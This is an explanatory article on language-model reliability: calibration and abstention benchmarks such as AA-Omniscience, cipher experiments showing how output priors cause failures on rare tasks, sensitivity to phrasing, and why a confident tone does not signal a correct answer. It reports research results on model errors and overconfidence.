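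They had more success by separating the two tasks. The model learned to state its confidence, and a program withheld any answer whose confidence was below the threshold. Averaging the reward over all thresholds gives the same kind of reward for honest confidence as RLCR. On a hard set of mathematics problems, withholding answers in this way improved the ratio of right to wrong answers by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5. (These factors assume that the published figures use natural logarithms.)

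On SimpleQA, whose questions were unlike its training problems, the small model answered far fewer questions correctly than Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its calibration error was similar to theirs. This supports the point in OpenAI's summary that it can be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one that has learned a little has to work out which questions it can answer.

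### Current results

A test called AA-Omniscience measures both a model's knowledge and whether it declines to answer when unsure. The original version (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tools, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, wrong or not attempted.

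The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. The test also reports a "hallucination rate":

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted).

This measure covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Despite its name, it is not the share of all replies that are false.

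The table's Claude Fable 5.2 figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision, and the rest come from Jackson and colleagues. Figures marked ≈ are calculated from the published ones.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), 2025 | 39% | ≈49% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Grok 4, 2025 | 39% | ≈39% | 64% | ≈0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, 2025 | 36% | ≈31% | ≈49% | 4.8 |
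| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max), 2026 | 79% | ≈12% | ≈57% | 67 |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in 2025, when only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the revised test with a far higher score, even though the revision removed questions that had become too easy. It doesn't get 21% of the questions right, and it answers about 12% wrongly, so its hallucination rate is between about 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding in the published scores. It makes far fewer errors than Claude 4.1 Opus mainly because it knows more, not because it declines a larger share of what it doesn't know.

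Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. When it does not answer correctly, it almost always declines or gives a partial answer. But a low rate is not evidence of knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, presumably because it declines most questions.

A high hallucination rate does not prove poor judgement either. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of 100 questions. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, it should answer them all, and on average it will get 80 right and 20 wrong. Its net score is 60, but its hallucination rate is 100%, because it answered all 20 of the questions it did not get right instead of declining any. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of 57% could therefore include many reasonable guesses, and distinguishing them from bluffs would require knowing its confidence in each answer.

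Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compare Claude Fable 5.2 with an imaginary, more cautious model that answers 50% of questions correctly and 2% incorrectly, a hallucination rate of 4%. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Fable scores 67 and the cautious model 48. With a penalty of 9, Fable scores −29 and the cautious model 32. The two score the same at a penalty of 2.9, which fits a user who wants an answer only when it is at least 74% likely to be right.

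## Why a model succeeds on one prompt and fails on a similar one

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet, wrapping round from z to a. Someone who can undo a shift of 13 can undo a shift of 12 in the same way. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same sentence in both ciphers. It correctly decoded the shift of 13 as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but decoded the shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

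A language model's success on one prompt is weaker evidence that it will succeed on a similar one than a pupil's success would be, because the two prompts can differ in ways that affect the network's output but seem unimportant to a person. A teacher who saw a pupil solve one problem and fail a similar one would conclude that the pupil had never understood the method.

### Common tasks and likely answers

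McCoy and colleagues predicted that pretraining would make a model's accuracy depend on how often the task appears in web text, how probable the correct output is as a piece of text and, to a lesser degree, how probable the input is. They expected this even for tasks with one right answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant. Task frequency can differ greatly between similar tasks. For example, the cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet is more than 100 times as common in web text as the one that shifts it 12, because people in online forums use the 13-place shift to hide spoilers.

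To vary the probability of the output, the researchers started with 100 sentences from a news site. They replaced some words with unlikely ones that had the same number of letters and tokens, then shuffled the words to make the least likely versions. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

The table shows some of GPT-4's results. The letter-counting figures are from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025).

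| Task | What varies | Common or likely | Rare or unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating into Pig Latin | The variant of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
| Decoding a simple cipher | The decoded sentence | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | The reversed list | 97% | 53% |
| Counting letters | Whether the answer is 30 or 29 | 97% | 17% |
| Encoding with a shift of 13 | The sentence to encode | 21% | 11% |

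The letter-counting result probably reflects the fact that the number 30 is more common in text than 29. Difficulty doesn't easily explain the result, since a list of 29 letters is slightly easier to count than a list of 30.

GPT-4 is an old model, and it had to answer most of these questions without writing out any steps. McCoy and colleagues claim that rare cases are harder for such models, not impossible. They also leave post-training out of their analysis because they assume that pretraining, which is much longer, shapes the model more.

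### How a strong prior beats an imperfect reading

The reason they give for the effect of output probability comes from Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output).

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate output fits the coded message. The second, the prior, is how probable that output is as ordinary text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every output but one, so the prior has no effect. A network rarely decodes the message perfectly, so several outputs remain possible and the prior helps determine which one it chooses.

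Suppose a coded message says "She fed the cot", and the only other candidate is "She fed the cat". The prior makes "cat" 1,000 times as likely as "cot". Suppose also that the model reads each coded letter correctly 90% of the time, and otherwise mistakes it for one of the other 25 letters at random, a 0.4% chance for each. Reading the middle letter of the last word as "o" is then 0.9/0.004, or 225, times as likely if the word is "cot" as if it is "cat". The prior outweighs this evidence, so the model gives "cot" a probability of only 225/1,225, or 18%.

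| Chance of reading a letter correctly | Evidence for "cot" from the letter | Probability of "cot" |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 225 to 1 | 18% |
| 99% | 2,475 to 1 | 71% |
| 99.9% | 24,975 to 1 | 96% |

If the message had said "She fed the cat", the model would almost certainly have decoded it correctly, even with the least accurate reading of the letters. A model can therefore succeed on one sentence and fail on the other with the same decoding skill. The example also helps explain why models do better on common tasks. A model that has had more practice with a shift of 13 reads the letters more accurately, so it depends less on the prior.

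McCoy and colleagues use this calculation to describe the problem a text predictor has to solve, and they expect a good predictor to behave accordingly. They don't claim that the network performs the calculation.

Such a prior can be measured when the input contains no evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models strings of random letters and asked which of the 26 alphabet shifts had produced them. A random string is no evidence for any particular shift, but all three models gave some shifts clearly higher probability than others. Gemma 3 4B concentrated its probability on a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues suggest may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher's shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely. The largest model has only about 4 billion parameters, so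 the experiment is evidence that such priors exist, but it doesn't show how strong they are in a frontier system.

### What reasoning training has removed

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their earlier tests on o1, a model that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason in a chain of thought before answering. They found that o1 was nearly as accurate on rare tasks as on common ones. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%.

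Scores this close to 100% can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list alphabetically than in reverse. When the encoded sentences were unlikely, it was better at decoding them if their letters had been shifted by 13 places rather than 12.

o1 was still less accurate when the correct answer was unlikely text. On the cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 92% for the most likely sentences to 47% for the least likely, a gap of 45 points compared with GPT-4's 38. o1 made about five-sixths fewer errors than GPT-4 on likely answers and about two-fifths fewer on unlikely ones, so reasoning helped most when the answer was already likely. o1 also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely, so it avoided some errors by taking longer. OpenAI has not published how it built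 o1, and other differences from GPT-4 may account for part of the improvement.

Larger models also lose less performance when a task is rare in the training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) tested this by inserting examples of two artificial tasks into a pretraining corpus at chosen frequencies. Larger models learned the tasks even when examples were rare, while smaller ones did not. Because the experimenters set the frequencies, this is better evidence that frequency causes the difference than any comparison of tasks that happen to be common or rare on the web.

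Rare words lower a model's accuracy much less than rare tasks do. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) gave models pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical, and counted how often the model gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Replacing common words with very rare ones made the sentences far less probable but lowered the accuracy of seven base models by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Both sentences in a pair contain rare words, so most of the drop in probability cancels out when the two are compared. Accuracy fell further when the model needed knowledge of a particular word, such as whether a verb can take an object, but changed little when an ending or a word like "these" showed which sentence was grammatical.

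A much larger gap appears in programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested five frontier models on 80 problems. The best solved all of them in Python or JavaScript, but in rare languages such as Brainfuck and Whitespace the models scored between 0% and 11%. The designers of those languages made them hard to use on purpose, so the low scores may reflect difficulty as well as rarity. A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) described a way around the problem. In metaprogramming, an agent writes code that produces other code, so it can do much of the work in a familiar language. By that study's count, Brainfuck files are about 100,000 times rarer than Python files in a standard collection of public code.

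Reasoning training has nearly eliminated the drop in performance on rare versions of simple text procedures, at least when the examples are otherwise easy, but it has done much less to reduce the drop when the correct answer is unlikely. The best direct measurement of that second drop is still on o1, a two-year-old model, and none of the 2026 studies repeats it on a current frontier model.

### Other causes, and how to tell them apart

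Frequency is only one possible reason why two similar prompts get different results. Each explanation predicts that a different change to the prompt will help.

| Suspected cause | Change to try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely answer | Keep the task but make the right answer more ordinary text | Accuracy rises |
| Token boundaries | Put spaces between the letters of a word | Accuracy rises without written reasoning |
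| Too little computation | Let the model write out its steps | Accuracy rises most on tasks with many steps |
| Resemblance to a familiar question | Change the setting but keep the logic | The model stops giving the stock answer |
| Wording | Rephrase the question without changing its meaning | The answer changes |

Written reasoning alone is a poor test, because it also lets a model spell out words, reread the question and reconsider its first guess.

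**Token boundaries.** Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and told it to reply with only the number. In ten attempts, it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few chunks, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than eight letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

Two details suggest that token boundaries didn't cause the cipher failures. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, it got 99.9% right, so it could identify the letters in its tokens. Their unlikely sentences also had as many tokens as the likely ones. Even in the DEEPSEEK case, V3 may have been able to spell the word but unable to use the spelling, because it had to give the number before writing any letters.

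**Too little computation.** A network does a fixed amount of work for each token, so a model that must answer immediately can't carry out a long procedure. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) scrambled 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and asked models to restore them. The prior should favour such stock phrases, but none of the 12 models restored more than about 31% of them when answering directly.

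With written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 20% to 62% and GPT-4o from 23% to 38%, which suggests that a lack of computation had been a large part of the problem. But Qwen-3-14B hardly improved, and Qwen-3-8B got slightly worse, from 16% to 13%.

A model can fail on a prompt that resembles a familiar question but has a different answer. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, as people usually would for such a short distance, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They wrote 500 everyday questions in which a tempting answer breaks a condition that the question states or implies. Error rates were 3.6% for a Gemini model, 8.8% for a GPT model, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

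In a second test, a short biography fitted two similar scientists until the last detail ruled one out. The models often chose the wrong scientist even when they could answer separate questions about the relevant facts, so a lack of knowledge does not explain all of these errors.

Hu and colleagues explain both results by frequency. They prove that if one association is common enough in the training text, the model will give the answer it suggests. But the proof assumes that the prompt does nothing to favour the right association over the wrong one, which is close to assuming the conclusion. They accept that a model may avoid the mistake if the two cues often appeared together in its training text. Their experiments show that models give tempting but wrong answers, but the link to counts in pretraining text remains a hypothesis.

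Post-training may make a model more sensitive to how a question is phrased. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), Cox, Xu and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on factual questions. In one version of the test, they sampled six answers to each of two phrasings of a question and calculated what share of the variation in the answers was between the phrasings. That share would be about 17% if phrasing made no difference. On TriviaQA, it was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model. On Natural Questions, the figures were 26% and 32%.

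The base model was therefore already sensitive to phrasing, and post-training made it slightly more so. Sharpening alone could produce such an increase. Suppose a base model gives an answer a probability of 60% under one phrasing and 45% under another, and only one other answer is possible. Sharpening these probabilities by squaring and rescaling them gives 69% and 40%, which widens the gap from 15 points to 29. A model that always gave its most likely answer would give different answers to the two phrasings.

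One pair of small models from 2023 is too little evidence for a general conclusion, and another study suggests the opposite. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), by Lexin Zhou, Wout Schellaert and colleagues, compared successive models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Those with more parameters and more post-training were generally more stable across natural rephrasings, although they remained unstable in some areas. This comparison does not separate the effects of size and post-training, whereas Cox and colleagues held size constant.

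Better instructions can also narrow the gap between prompts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to generate instructions that spell out a strategy for a task. The method improved cipher decoding most for the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to wrap round the end of the alphabet. Ku and colleagues draw the general lesson that a failure may reflect the test conditions rather than a missing ability. Psychologists describe this as the distinction between performance and competence.

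### Reliability on easy questions

Current models still succeed on one question and fail on a similar one, even when most people find the questions easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues wrote 136 sets of four closely related questions, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture or following a simple rule for editing text. They asked 18 models each of the 544 questions six times. On a single try, the top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time.

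A stricter score measures how often a model would answer all four questions in a set correctly, four times each. The top five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%. Some drop is inevitable because each set gives a model 16 chances to fail. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The leading models do better than that because their errors cluster on particular questions.

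GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case, with 97.9% of the questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right in all four. Repeating a question hardly ever changes its result, so almost all of its remaining unreliability comes from differences between questions. But across all 18 models, questions that a model always failed accounted for only about half of the shortfall, and chance variation between tries accounted for the rest.

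When one of the top 12 models failed any question in a set of four, it usually failed only that one and answered the other three correctly all six times. Different models also tended to fail the same question. In one set about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version was answered wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong attempts for the other three versions combined. Kelly and colleagues had checked that all four versions followed the same logic. Something in that version evidently misleads models from rival companies, but the test doesn't show what it is.

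Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Most often, the model misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted. That share is partly due to the test itself, since 58% of the questions came with an image. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle in which one condition had been changed.

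More reasoning helped with text far more than with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score on mathematical and symbolic questions rose from 55% to 97.5%, but its score on vision questions rose only from 67% to 70%. This pattern fits the table of causes if the text errors came from too little computation and the vision errors came from misreading the image, because further reasoning cannot recover a detail that the network never picked up.

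The test includes only questions that had made at least one model fail during development, so these rates don't show how often models err in everyday use. The questions weren't trivial for people either. Individuals working with pen and paper got 91% of the original questions right, less than the best models got on a single try. No one gave people the stricter test of answering four versions of each question, four times each.

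### Why the answer doesn't look different

A chatbot's tone is a much poorer sign that it is out of its depth than a person's, since people usually hesitate or give a vague answer. Fine-tuning on example answers teaches a chatbot the form of a competent reply, which it can produce whether or not the content is right. Post-training also often adds overconfidence, which makes tone even less reliable. GPT-4's sentence about the apocalypse was better English than a half-decoded message would have been, because the same prior that made the decoding wrong also made the sentence read well.

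In a 2024 comparison of earlier and later models, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues found that the early ones often avoided questions they couldn't answer. The later models, which were larger and had more post-training, were right more often, but they also gave many more answers that seemed sensible and were wrong. People checking the answers frequently missed these errors. The researchers also found no range of easy questions on which users could safely stop checking the later models' answers.

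Evidence from 2026 partly supports this. About 40% of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues studied were near misses, either off by one or wrong in a single element. Models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of wrong attempts. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so it isn't clear that a hedge is a useful warning.

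A user's own sense of difficulty is no more reliable a guide to whether a model will succeed. In the same study, models tended to do best on the kinds of question people found hardest, and worst on those people found easiest. People were least accurate at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the tasks people did most accurately, but the models were weakest at them.

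Rephrasing a question is a better way to check an answer than judging the tone of the reply. Cox and colleagues used the agreement among 12 answers to predict whether the chat version of Llama 2 was right. The AUROC was 0.79 when all 12 answers came from one phrasing of a TriviaQA question, and 0.84 when they came from six phrasings, with two answers each. For the base model, it was about 0.88 either way. Rephrasing can reveal an error that depends on the phrasing, but not one that occurs with every phrasing, such as the advice to walk to the car wash.
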